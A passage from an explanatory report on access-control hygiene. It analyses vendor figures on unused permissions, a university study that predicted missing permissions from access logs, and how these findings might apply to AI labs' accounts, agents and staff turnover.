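Oso's headline figure, that 96% of permissions go unused, somewhat overstates the problem, because in most applications only 4 workers in 100 did anything at all. Much of the unused access therefore belongs to people who never open the program. The 17% of permissions that active workers used is a better guide to how much surplus access active staff have. The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 4% of workers were active in every application and used 17% of their permissions, less than 1% of all permissions would be used, rather than 4%, so a few heavily used applications presumably raise the average.

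Sonrai's title confuses identities with permissions. The company found that 92% of identities with sensitive permissions had not used them, which doesn't mean that 92% of sensitive permissions went unused. Of those identities, 87% belonged to software rather than people.

Unused access isn't always unnecessary, either. An engineer may go 90 days without using a permission to restore a database, but still need it after a crash. Sonrai says customers that block unused sensitive permissions receive an average of only six requests per 90 days to restore one. If that is accurate, most unused permissions are unnecessary, at least in ordinary businesses, though research staff would probably ask more often.

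Logs can also help identify permissions that people are meant to have but lack. Bauer describes a building at Carnegie Mellon University where people opened doors and used computers with their phones. A program analyzed 10,911 uses over 16 months to find which resources the same people tended to use, then predicted missing permissions from those patterns. At a sensible setting, about 70% of its predictions were right, and it found about 55% of the missing permissions. Surplus access is harder to detect this way because a permission that nobody uses leaves no pattern in the logs.

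A manager mostly learns who has access by seeing who works on what, so her impression reflects the permissions people use. If active staff use 17% of their permissions, she learns nothing from ordinary work about the other 83%. She could know very well how her teams work and still badly underestimate how many people could open their files.

### How far this applies to AI labs

None of these experiments, interviews or measurements took place at a frontier lab. The mathematics still applies there, but the percentages don't carry over. A lab's security engineers are far more skilled than students with ten minutes' training, and they can write their own software to trace access. Their systems are also much larger than a music department's and span many suppliers, each with its own rules for settling conflicts.

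The figures for AI labs could be higher or lower than those in the vendors' data. Labs are young, so they have had less time than an old bank to accumulate forgotten accounts. But they have grown very quickly, staff change teams often, and AI agents need accounts too. Veza found 17 machine identities for every human one at the companies it studied, and a lab that runs thousands of agents might well have a higher ratio.

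The interview findings probably apply best to AI labs, because any large company separates the people who decide on access from the people who set it up. The interviewers did not visit any for-profit companies or very large organisations, but they expected most of their findings to hold there. Jasmine Wang's account of the executive's inbox fits the pattern closely.

Labs may also depend more than they realise on long-serving engineers like Ralf. Someone who joined a lab when it had 200 employees may be the only one who remembers why an old program can read the training data. Other labs recruit such people eagerly, and when one leaves, the first lab loses the person who best knows its weak points to a competitor.
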